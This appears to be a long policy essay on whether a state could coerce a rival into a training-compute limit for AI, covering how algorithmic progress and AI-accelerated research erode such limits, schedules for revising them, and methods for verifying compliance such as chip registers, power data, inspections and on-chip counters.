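Researchers need compute to find better methods, so a limit on compute might slow the discovery of methods that get around it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested this idea by listing 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimating from the original papers how much compute each took to develop.

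Developing better algorithms has usually taken very little compute. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would allow a run two and a half million times larger. Nine of the 36 innovations Barnett examined needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers only had to check that they worked. Barnett finds that about half of the 36 would have been possible even if no researcher could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or more than eight H100s.

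These caps are also much stricter than the demand considered here. Barnett imagines limiting a researcher's total compute in a given period, or the number of chips a researcher may own. The demand would limit only single training runs, so the target could still run as many experiments below the limit as its chips allow.

For innovations that needed significant compute, the amount used to develop them grew about 2.5× a year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A team could spread that total over many smaller runs, so even MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP per run would not prevent the work.

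The strongest objection to Barnett's result is that a published paper shows only the part of a discovery that takes the least compute. His figures omit failed experiments and the later work of checking that an idea holds up in a large model. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has said that improvements that look promising in small models often disappoint in big ones. Gundlach and colleagues add the opposite problem, that an important method may look ordinary until someone tries it at scale. On their account, limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

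How much this helps a coercer depends on the size of the limit. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the target's researchers can still test ideas at the largest scale they are allowed to use, so the cap hides only methods whose benefits first appear in larger runs. A lower cap hides more methods. If every developer had stopped at the size of GPT-2, they might never have learned that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason, because GPT-2 was probably too weak for it to work. But a limit imposed now wouldn't erase what developers have already learned from larger models. And if the coercer's own companies kept training above the limit, the target could read their papers, hire their staff or steal their methods.

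Whitfill and colleagues offer a more pessimistic model of research, in which the compute available for experiments is the only thing that restrains progress. In the long run, efficiency then grows in step with experimental compute:

growth rate of efficiency = k × growth rate of experimental compute

where k is a constant. If efficiency has been growing 3.5× a year, halving the growth rate of experimental compute would reduce this to √3.5, or about 1.9× a year. A hundredfold gain would take a little over seven years instead of less than four. (The rates are exponential, which is why halving one means taking a square root.)

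In this model, a cap on a country's total chips looks effective because it would eventually stop experimental compute from growing. A limit on the size of single runs would not stop that growth, because the target could keep buying chips and could use the chips freed from forbidden runs for experiments. In the model, then, a limit on run size would stop improvement from larger runs but might slightly speed up improvement from better algorithms.

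The evidence on this point is thin. Whitfill and colleagues made compute the only restraint in their model partly to simplify the mathematics, and they tested the rest of their theory on two families of models. Still, Barnett's history and their model both suggest that a limit near the frontier would do little to slow the research that weakens it.

### What happens if AI speeds up AI research

All the rates so far describe research that people did, mostly with modest help from AI. If AI systems now do a growing share of the work, a coercer can't assume that efficiency will keep improving at its old pace. A training-compute limit would not prevent AI systems from doing this work, since it restricts neither inference nor small experiments.

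Estimates of the present speed-up vary widely. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, collected several of them in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026):

- A study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought the result too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.
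- Staff at Anthropic, in an internal survey in April 2026, put the figure at about 4×.
- Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated 1.7× for the work of AI research as a whole.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, settled on 2× for coding.

Records of finished work also point to some speed-up. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, added a piece of code that would normally take very high effort on about 2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. The increase is large, but it concerns one software product, and more code does not necessarily mean better training methods.

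Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor, because researchers also spend time waiting for experiments to finish and deciding what to try next. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes coding four times as fast. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of its former time, a speed-up of 1.6×. Even if coding took no time, the speed-up would be only 2×.

If research speeds up by some factor, the lifetime of a compute limit is divided by that factor. At 10× a year, a margin of 100 lasts two years. It would last 20 months if research as a whole became 1.2 times as fast, about 14 months at 1.7 times, and six months at 4 times. At the older rate of 3× a year, the same speed-ups give 3.5 years, 2.5 years and about one year. The figures for 1.7 times are the closest to a present-day estimate, since Greenblatt's number covers research as a whole, but they assume that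 when researchers work faster, discovery speeds up equally.

A fixed compute limit could become ineffective much sooner if better AI researchers find methods that produce still better AI researchers on the same chips. The pace would depend on what economists call returns to research, represented here by r, where doubling the total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1, because ideas then become harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

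Ho explains in his review for Epoch AI why newer evidence could raise or lower these estimates. Analysts had calculated r on the assumption that efficiency grows 3× a year. If the true rate is nearer 10×, each unit of research has been more productive than they thought, and r should be higher. But if much of the gain came from training larger models, research contributed less, and r should be lower. Ho now thinks a runaway acceleration is less likely than he did before, but he still sees a roughly 15% chance that efficiency will improve by five orders of magnitude in one year after AI research is automated. In that case, a run of 10^26 FLOP at the end of the year would achieve what required 10^31 FLOP at the start.

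Two reports from the second half of 2026 examine what else might hold automated research back. One, by Phil Trammell for Epoch AI, argues that a million artificial researchers may be hard to use well, because someone has to divide the work among them and combine the results. The other, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), concludes that a shortage of training data would slow an acceleration but not stop it. Patel and Han note a reason to expect less of a slowdown. Greenblatt pointed out to them that many past improvements in data came from testing which mixtures trained better models, and that automated researchers could do much of this testing with small runs.

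A coercer would find it hard to tell which of these futures had occurred in the target's laboratories, because better algorithms don't change how a cluster looks in satellite images or how much power it draws. The target would know how much more its permitted runs could do than when the limit was set, but the coercer would have to guess from the models the target chose to release and from progress at the coercer's own companies. The target might train the model the coercer feared before the coercer discovered that the 10^26 FLOP limit no longer protected it.

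## Whether the limit can be revised without becoming an open-ended demand

A coercer that expects better algorithms to weaken its compute limit could reserve the right to lower the number later. The limit would stay useful, but the target would no longer know what it was agreeing to. This objection has four steps:

1. A fixed limit eventually permits the model that the coercer fears, because that model takes less training compute every year.
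2. The coercer therefore has to be able to lower the limit.
3. If the coercer can lower the limit, the target can't know how much it will finally have to give up.
4. A demand of unknown size is not a limited war aim.

On this argument, a compute limit is either too weak to satisfy the coercer or too open-ended for the target to accept.

### Testing the argument

Step 1 is true given enough time, but a war aim doesn't have to last forever. If a hundredfold safety margin lasts two to four years, a coercer that wanted two years to negotiate a treaty might accept a fixed limit. Whether a fixed limit is enough also depends on what the coercer fears. If it mainly fears being overtaken, it may accept a limit of 10^26 FLOP that both states keep to, since new methods available to both will improve both sides' models. Those improvements would still worry a coercer that fears a superintelligence nobody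 can control.

Step 2 leaves out other remedies. The coercer could demand a lower number from the start, as MIRI does partly to allow for better algorithms, or try to slow research on algorithms. Lowering the number may also not solve the problem, because a target held to 10^25 instead of 10^26 could recover some of the difference by letting its models reason for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing legal thresholds all depend on training compute and that none creates a duty concerning inference.

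Step 3 is the weakest, because a limit can change without the coercer choosing the change. A tenant whose rent follows a published price index doesn't know next year's rent, but knows the landlord can't set it arbitrarily. The argument therefore works only against limits that the coercer can change at will.

Even a fair rule becomes a much larger demand if it keeps lowering the limit indefinitely as algorithms improve. If efficiency grows 10× a year, a limit of 10^26 operations must fall to 10^22 within four years to have the same effect. At 3× a year, this takes about eight years. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about a week, so the demand would by then affect university laboratories. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. *Mechanisms to Verify International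 Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors must either monitor more and more computing capacity over time or monitor a great deal of it from the start.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use "enforcement breaking point" to mean the point at which a policy stops working. They expect that as limits fall, inspectors will still be able to track new chips and watch known ones, but not find hidden ones. A limit that moves therefore needs a floor below which it will never go. With a floor, the target knows how low the limit could go, but the coercer's protection will eventually run out.

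### A schedule of reductions

The two sides could write every reduction into the original terms. Suppose the limit starts at 10^26 FLOP, falls by two-thirds each year and stops at 10^24. After three years it would be 3.7 × 10^24. The target would know the full schedule before it complied, and would recognise any further demand as a breach. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 similarly listed by name the battleships that each power had to scrap.

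Nobody knows the right rate, however. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year and the limit falls by a factor s, then after t years:

effective compute of a permitted run = starting limit × (g ÷ s)^t

If the limit is cut threefold each year while efficiency grows 10× a year, the largest permitted run after three years would have 37 times as much effective compute as at the start. If efficiency grew only 1.57× a year, the lowest of the published estimates, it would have a seventh as much as at the start. Progress can also come in jumps that a schedule of cuts can't account for. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the 3× rate.

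A coercer would insist on the same steep cuts whether it wanted insurance against these risks or wanted to weaken its rival. The schedule is therefore open to abuse mainly while the two sides are writing it. The target could train its largest permitted models just before each cut and keep them afterwards.

### A joint technical body

Experts from both sides could instead base the limit on evidence. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a panel that tests models on a broad range of abilities and adjusts the limit when a model reaches a given score with less compute than the previous best. They want a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

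Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a "Coalition Technical Body" would test models trained within the limits and propose changes to those limits. The body's director could lower a limit immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto on the council.

If the target can veto revisions, it can keep the limit at 10^26 long after better algorithms have made that limit too loose, but without a veto it has agreed to whatever the others decide. One compromise would let experts from third countries set the limit, but allow them to lower it by no more than threefold a year and never below the floor. The terms should also forbid repeated emergency cuts, since a director who could renew a 30-day cut could make it permanent.

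A body that can only lower the limit looks like a tool of the coercer. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips with built-in restrictions, expects states to keep renegotiating the maximum size of clusters without such chips. They would lower that limit if oversight worked badly and raise it if AI proved less dangerous than expected. In the EU, there is pressure to raise the threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the AI Act's threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly, and notes that the Act contains no formula for updating it. A coercer would seldom feel pressure to raise its limit, so the terms would have to state what evidence would lead to an increase.

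The target would also have to open its models to foreign testers. Some might copy its best methods for use at home, and the target could respond by keeping those methods out of the models it submits.

### An expiry date

If the limit expires after two years, the target gives up two years of larger training runs and keeps its chips. The coercer may never need to revise the number, because a hundredfold margin could last that long. An expiring limit would suit a coercer that wanted time for a specific task, such as improving its cyber defences or turning a ceasefire into a treaty. How to get from a ceasefire to a treaty is still unsettled. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists both de-escalation and the move from threats of sabotage to a verified agreement among its open research questions.

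Both sides could abuse an expiry date. The target could spend the two years buying chips and testing methods in small runs, then start a run of 10^28 FLOP the day after the limit ended. The coercer would see these preparations and might demand an extension while its bombers were still in range. A target that expects repeated extensions has little reason to value the date.

Scher and colleagues chose unlimited duration for their treaty because they think even a five-year pause might be too short to make superintelligence safe. Before leaving, a state would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. An expiry date helps a coercer whose problem will be smaller in two years, but not one that fears superintelligence, since it will probably be more worried by then.

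### Restrictions on research

A coercer could also leave the number alone and try to stop the research that weakens it. Scher and colleagues' draft restricts work on:

- training methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper in compute;
- ways of spreading training across many sites, outside monitored facilities;
- better AI chips and better ways to manufacture them.

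Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would check the code before a run began. If this worked, a given number of operations would produce roughly the same capability year after year, and nobody would need to lower the limit.

Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, since most people obey the law and investors would leave. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenth of the effort would cut it from 10× a year to about 1.26× (10^0.1). A hundredfold margin would then last 20 years instead of two. The real benefit would probably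 be smaller, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas. They could also give more of the work to AI systems, which Scher notes are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers.

This is a far heavier demand on a target under threat than a halt to large training runs. Scher's 28 ways of checking compliance include interviews with scientists, foreign auditors stationed in laboratories, monitoring software on work computers and lie detectors. Even these could miss a good deal, because many useful innovations need fewer than eight H100s and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

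A ban on research would also be open-ended, because the definition of forbidden research can change even if the compute limit does not. Under the draft, the technical body can redefine the restricted categories as conditions change, subject to the same vetoes. A coercer that held this power alone could forbid new training methods this year and much of computer science later. A one-sided ban would also fail technically, because the coercer's discoveries would leak to the target.

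### Which losses a coercer could undo

Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Barnett's judgement | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI and gains from longer thinking; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of one; the release of AI that can operate and spread without people |
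| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training across scattered sites; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; a lack of deterrence and enforcement |

The losses that can be reversed are mostly political. A state can restore the credibility of its threats after letting it lapse, but it can't make researchers forget a better training method. A coercer therefore has a reason to include research restrictions in its original terms instead of adding them after the limit has failed.

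Lowering the limit also achieves little after the target has trained the model that the coercer feared. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run, and that nobody knows how to verify that every copy has been deleted. The coercer would then want to control inference, which is a different and more intrusive demand.

Barnett finds no clear points of no return, and so advises governments to act early. That is reasonable for the measures he recommends, such as tracking chips and sharing information, which impose a fairly light burden. But a coercer could use the same reasoning to justify a lower limit at any time, by claiming that the next breakthrough might be irreversible. The target could never prove otherwise. Barnett's ratings are also judgements, so the two sides can't use them to determine how large a cut would be enough.

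### A second request from State A

Suppose State A has been bombing State B's data centres, and stops when B accepts a limit of 10^26 FLOP. A's own companies are under no limit. A year later A asks B to accept 10^25, because algorithms have become ten times as efficient.

If A is sincere, it is only asking to restore the original bargain, since 10^25 operations now achieve what 10^26 did before. But B would receive the same request if A sought dominance and wanted to hold B's models in place while its own improved. Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary too widely to settle whether A's claim of a tenfold gain is honest. If the gain were only threefold, the right limit would be 3.3 × 10^25. B knows how much its own methods have improved, but if it reports a threefold gain, A can't easily tell whether B is hiding progress.

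B also has to think about the following years. If A asks for another tenfold cut every year, the limit will be 10^24 after two years and 10^23 after three. Each cut would leave B less able to resist the next, which is the commitment problem Fearon described. B might therefore refuse a limit of 10^25 even if it could tolerate that limit.

B also has a reputational reason to refuse. In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser argues that targets resist powerful states partly to avoid inviting more demands. A coercer can offset this concern by asking for less or offering something in return, but it has to recognise the concern first, and Sechser argues that military strength makes the information needed to do so harder to get.

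B could learn a good deal about A's motives from how A revised the limit over time. In the second year, a sincere A would decide based on the evidence and might leave the limit alone if progress had slowed. A dominance-seeking A would ask for 10^24 regardless of the test results, and in the third year it might add a cap on B's total chips. But B would learn this only after giving up much of its program.

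It needs evidence in the first year, and the most useful kind is an action that a dominance-seeking A would find expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that B starts out thinking the two kinds of A equally likely. A sincere A would make the request with 60% probability and a dominance-seeking A with 90%. Once the request arrives, B's confidence that A is sincere falls to:

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9) = 40%

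Now A offers to keep to 10^25 itself and to admit B's inspectors. A sincere A would do this with 70% probability and a dominance-seeking A with 10%. B's confidence rises to:

(0.4 × 0.7) ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 82%

The offer would persuade B less if A had already trained much stronger models, because A would then be giving up less. A could make the offer more persuasive by showing that the request followed from a test both states had chosen before the bombing stopped, or by giving B access to A's models for medicine and industry. A careful study of algorithmic progress would help much less, since A could publish the same study even if it were seeking dominance.

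None of this evidence binds A's next government. A new leader in the third year would inherit bombers, inspection records and a precedent for lowering the limit.

### Whether arms control is a precedent

States have revised arms limits before without being accused of bad faith. The 1991 START I treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each, and the 2010 New START treaty set the limit for the United States and Russia at 1,550. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes technical changes easier to adopt than full amendments. A coercer could say it is only asking for the same flexibility.

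But the United States and Russia negotiated New START as a new treaty, and both accepted its lower limit. Neither could tighten the old treaty on its own. Scher and colleagues collect similar precedents. States have never amended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty, and have relied on review conferences or further agreements instead. These revisions were acceptable because states could refuse them, which a state under threat of bombing cannot do. Such a state may come to expect that each concession will bring another demand, as Iraq did in the 1990s.

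Arms-control limits needed revision less often than compute limits would, because a warhead in 2010 was not vastly more destructive than one in 1991. Scher and colleagues plan a review conference every three years and admit that this may be too slow. Without a research ban, if algorithmic efficiency improved 10× a year, the same amount of compute would be 1,000 times as effective by the first conference.

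The draft contains one rule that a coercer could borrow. A state that attacks an AI program must publish the conditions on which it will stop and commit to stopping once they are met. A condition such as "compliance with the agreement" would still let the demands grow, because the agreement's limits can change. To prevent this, the attacker would have to specify the training-compute limit and the date from which it applies.

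A could also keep later reductions separate from the threat of force by promising to resume the strikes only if B breached the original 10^26 limit, and to offer concessions of its own in return for any lower limit. B could then refuse a limit of 10^25 without being bombed, so the end state would remain fixed. The risk would pass to A. If B refused every offer while algorithms went on improving, A would have to live with a limit that no longer protected it, or openly begin a new campaign with a new aim.

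## Verifying that a state has stopped large training runs

A state that accepts a limit of 10^26 FLOP has to convince others that every training run it declared stayed below the limit and that it carried out no other runs. Erben and colleagues distinguish the same two problems under the EU's AI Act, where a company might under-report the compute used to train a model or never report the model.

When inspectors know about a run, they can ask which chips the developer used and for how long, then compare the developer's compute total with the electricity it bought and the size of the finished model. Verifying that no forbidden run happened is harder because there is no particular run to examine. Inspectors have to rule out every place where one could have happened.

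Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the places where a state could train large models into data centres that inspectors know about and those they don't. A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever route is least likely to expose it, so verification is only about as good as its weakest part. For example, perfect records from 50 registered data centres are worth little if the state also has one that inspectors don't know about.

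A search that finds nothing also leaves some doubt. Suppose, for illustration, that a coercer sees a 20% chance of a hidden run, and that its search would find such a run 70% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a hidden run falls to:

(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 7%

To bring the chance of a hidden run down to 1%, the search would have to find 96% of such runs. If the coercer checks 500 innocent data centres using a test with a 1% false-alarm rate, it will wrongly suspect about five and might bomb them.

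Governments have little practice at verifying training compute. Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own figures for their compute rules and had no independent technical way to check them.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Who has the declared chips, and where | Smuggled chips and old chips with no records | Sales records do; an international register does not |
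| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres | Small sites, and what the chips are computing | Yes |
| Inspections | How many chips a site has and whether they are on | Sites that inspectors don't know about or can't enter | Yes, if the target agrees |
| Work records and partial re-computation | Whether declared work took place | Undeclared sites | Records do; a computer that both sides trust does not |
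| Reports built into chips | How many operations each chip performed | Chips that lack the feature or whose security has failed | Not in a form that would stop a state |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Potentially any violation | Small, loyal and well-guarded teams | Yes, with unknown reliability |

### Chip inventories

Inspectors can count chips most easily as they leave the factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors can keep tracking new chips even if the compute limit falls. But China is building its own supply chain, and a coercer targeting China could not count on access to the factories in it.

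The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require each country to register all its clusters larger than 16 H100s within 120 days, listing their locations and serial numbers, and to update the register at least every 90 days. Countries would give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so a country could not reduce its total just by reporting failures.

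Chips sold before the register began are the weak point in verification. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. It has traced only 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites and used public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Most are probably doing ordinary work for ordinary firms. But a year-long run of 10^26 operations needs only about 8,000 H100s, so 200,000 untraced chips of that speed could do 25 such runs.

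A register can omit small clusters, and the higher the compute limit, the larger the clusters it can omit. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that Scher and colleagues exempt, would take 730 days to reach their limit of 10^24 FLOP and 200 years to reach 10^26. A register that supported a limit of 10^26 could therefore exempt clusters of up to 1,600 H100s and keep the same two-year margin.

The difference matters because small sites are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find sites with 1,000 chips, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A coercer that demanded a limit of 10^24 FLOP would rely on inspectors to find clusters of 17 chips.

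The two-year margin also assumes that each exempt cluster works alone. Ten exempt clusters training one model together could reach 10^24 operations in 73 days, if they lost no time exchanging data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a state under a ban would have a strong reason to spread out its training, and that several sites with about 5,000 chips each might together manage a large run. It recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, since a state has to get the chips from somewhere even if the buildings that house them look ordinary.

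### Satellite images and power data

Analysts can identify large data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this method is reliable for sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might fail for smaller ones. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single analysis. If it is right, a site with just enough chips to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a year would fall slightly below it.

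A data center's electricity use gives some idea of what its chips are doing, since large training runs draw a lot of power for weeks. Ansari reports that software using power and other measurements has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where operators weren't trying to deceive it. Nobody had systematically tested such software against disguised work. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other work such as a climate simulation.

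Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much computation a dishonest operator could hide from a perfect electricity meter. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on many things that the operator controls. From measurements on Nvidia's A100 chip, they calculated that in the worst case the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do at its declared full speed. The figure can exceed 100% because chips perform some kinds of operation faster than others. It is an upper bound, but a work schedule designed to evade the meter hid at least 41%.

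The upper bound fell sharply, to 5.9%, when the inspector could also re-run the declared work and observe the chips' operating conditions.

If an operator could hide the same 5.9% at a site with 100,000 H100s, which have a combined peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s, it would have up to 5.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s for a secret run. That run would take about 196 days to reach 10^26 operations but only two days to reach 10^24. If the operator could hide 41%, the run would reach 10^26 in 28 days, about as fast as an open run on the same cluster. These figures are rough, because the A100 is an older chip and a large cluster may behave differently. They suggest that power meters can help inspectors with other evidence verify a limit near the frontier, but are not enough to verify a limit of 10^24 operations at a site this large.

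### Inspections

Inspectors could start work almost at once, without new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes them visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Nuclear inspectors already work this way. The IAEA reports more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities around the world.

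An inspector walking through a data centre can't easily tell by looking whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Powering off the chips removes the doubt. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires this wherever monitoring can't give enough assurance, with inspectors checking that the chips stay off. Barnett calls it a last resort because the country would also lose the use of its existing models. If the coercer can verify the limit only by shutting down data centres, it is demanding far more than a limit on training.

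A less drastic option is to slow the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas the answers to users' questions are short pieces of text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. The groups could still serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the developer's code, and existing equipment would need only small changes. The method would become less reliable if developers learned to train models with less communication between chips, and Barnett notes that AI companies keep publishing research on how to do this.

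All these measures depend on inspectors getting access to the sites. Some AI chips are probably in military data centres, and Barnett expects governments to resist inspections there, as Iraq and Iran did at some of their sites. Inspectors also need the right to visit undeclared sites, because otherwise they can confirm only what the target state chose to show them.

### Work records and partial re-computation

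If inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can ask what each one did. The operator keeps records of all its work, and the inspectors check whether the unexplained time is long enough for a forbidden run. Take a data centre with 50,000 H100s at 40% utilisation:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds = 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days

If the records account for 90% of 5.2 × 10^25 operations a month, 5.2 × 10^24 a month remain unexplained. A hidden run at that rate would need 19 months to reach 10^26 operations but less than six days to reach 10^24. So fairly imperfect records can be enough to verify a high limit, but verifying a low one requires almost complete records at every large site.

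The operator might falsify the records. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator compare several estimates of the same run, based on the hardware, the model's size and the energy used, and treat a more than tenfold difference between them as evidence of cheating. The regulator could do this cheaply under existing EU law, but a developer that falsified all its figures consistently would pass. A tenfold tolerance is also too loose for a coercer, which wants to catch runs ten times over the limit.

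Cloud companies could provide a second set of records, since they already log customers' computing use for billing. Erben and colleagues consider this technically feasible, but less useful where the developer and the cloud company belong to the same firm. In a dispute between states, the target's government might have power over both.

Repeating part of the training is a stronger test. A developer would hand over its code, data and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. Inspectors would rerun a few stages chosen at random and check whether they got roughly the same results. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake results it had never computed, so inspectors would need further tests to catch this.

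The inspectors also need a computer to repeat the work on. They could not be sure the results were genuine if they used the target's machines, and the target could not be sure its model was safe from theft if they used the coercer's. Baker and colleagues propose putting the computer in a room within a room. The inspectors would supply and secure the machines, while the target would guard the outside and control what information leaves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests neutral data centres that both parties build and guard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing "a tall order", and nobody is known to have built it for rival states.

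*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another design, in which a device computes a short code, called a hash, from each piece of traffic entering or leaving a data centre. The hash changes if the data change but doesn't reveal their content. The inspectors keep the hashes. If they later ask about a certain week, the operator has to show that its declared work would have produced exactly that traffic. The design is still a proposal, and finding hidden data centres would require other methods.

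### Reports built into chips

The most direct evidence would come from a chip that counted its own operations and signed the total with a code that nobody could forge. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and an owner who wanted to change the numbers could do so.

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have them. A hundredfold safety margin may last only two to four years as algorithms improve, so a compute limit could lose its value before most chops had the counters needed to verify it. Expert estimates collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to add this security, to its being impossible.

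The pessimists can point to chip security's poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the protection of a certified Intel security chip, and a government would have far more money and could work on the chips undisturbed in its own buildings. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

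Two compromises might make verification hardware available sooner. Ansari argues that chips don't have to prevent tampering as long as they reveal it, because inspectors could then treat a broken seal as a warning, as nuclear inspectors do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test a separate security processor in less than two years and attach it to existing chips. But in 2026 Ansari still considered counting operations on the chip a research problem, and concluded that the hardware most useful for checking treaties is also the least developed.

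### Whistleblowers and intelligence

People can reveal both hidden sites and false records, so they can help check both of the target's claims. Baker and colleagues note that hundreds of people typically help develop a leading model. Any of them might report a forbidden run, accidentally reveal something in an interview or become a source for a foreign intelligence agency. Governments have long experience with all three methods.

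Nobody knows how reliable human sources are. A state could limit a secret project to a few trusted people and watch them closely, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work. The attacks themselves might also discourage sources, because an engineer who would have reported a forbidden run to an international agency may not want to report it to a government that has just bombed the engineer's workplace.

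Intelligence agencies can collect evidence without the target's permission, but other countries can't easily check what they report. If a coercer resumed its strikes because of a secret source, it would have to either ask its allies to trust the evidence or show it to them and risk losing the source.

The models a country releases are another clue. Erben and colleagues suggest estimating a model's training compute from its test scores, since scores tend to rise with compute. This costs little, but a surprisingly good model might come from a better algorithm rather than a hidden run.

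Several imperfect methods may work well together. If three methods each miss half the hidden runs, and their failures are unrelated, together they miss only one in eight. But a state planning a secret run would try to defeat all three, so they would probably miss more than that. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have six largely independent ways of checking each other, each covering both declared and undeclared runs. They expect that a cheating state could get around the technical ones until engineers make substantial progress. For now, a coercer would have to rely mainly on satellites, inspectors, sales records and spies, which are better at finding large sites than at establishing what happens inside them.

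### A finished model is a separate problem

A compute limit lets the target keep models it has already trained, but a coercer may have gone to war over one particular model and want to be sure it is gone.

Barnett explains why nobody can prove that a government has deleted every copy of a model, even if it has. A model consists of its weights (the parameters it learned in training) and some code, and the weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training routinely creates many copies, because different chips hold the weights at the same time and developers regularly save them in case something fails. Even if secure logs recorded every copy, someone might be able to reconstruct the weights from physical signals that the hardware gives off, and the developer would be in the best position to do so. A stored copy also uses no chips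 or power, so none of the methods for monitoring data centres would detect it.

A coercer should not include deletion of a model in its end state, because the target could comply fully and still be unable to prove it. If the coercer had promised to stop bombing only when the model was gone, the bombing would have no clear end. Monitoring inference instead would require watching every computer able to run the model, however small.

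The target could also abandon a run at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and keep a saved copy. If it resumed on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, it would cross the 10^26 limit in about three days. Inspectors who update a chip register every 90 days would learn of this too late. They would also miss an entire 10^26 FLOP run on the same cluster, which takes only 29 days. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that a system which detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning." The coercer would need continuous monitoring at any site large enough to cross the limit quickly.

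### When the inspector is an enemy

Most proposals for checking AI agreements assume that both sides want the agreement. A state that accepts a compute limit under attack would open its data centres to the country that was bombing them, or to inspectors who report to that country.

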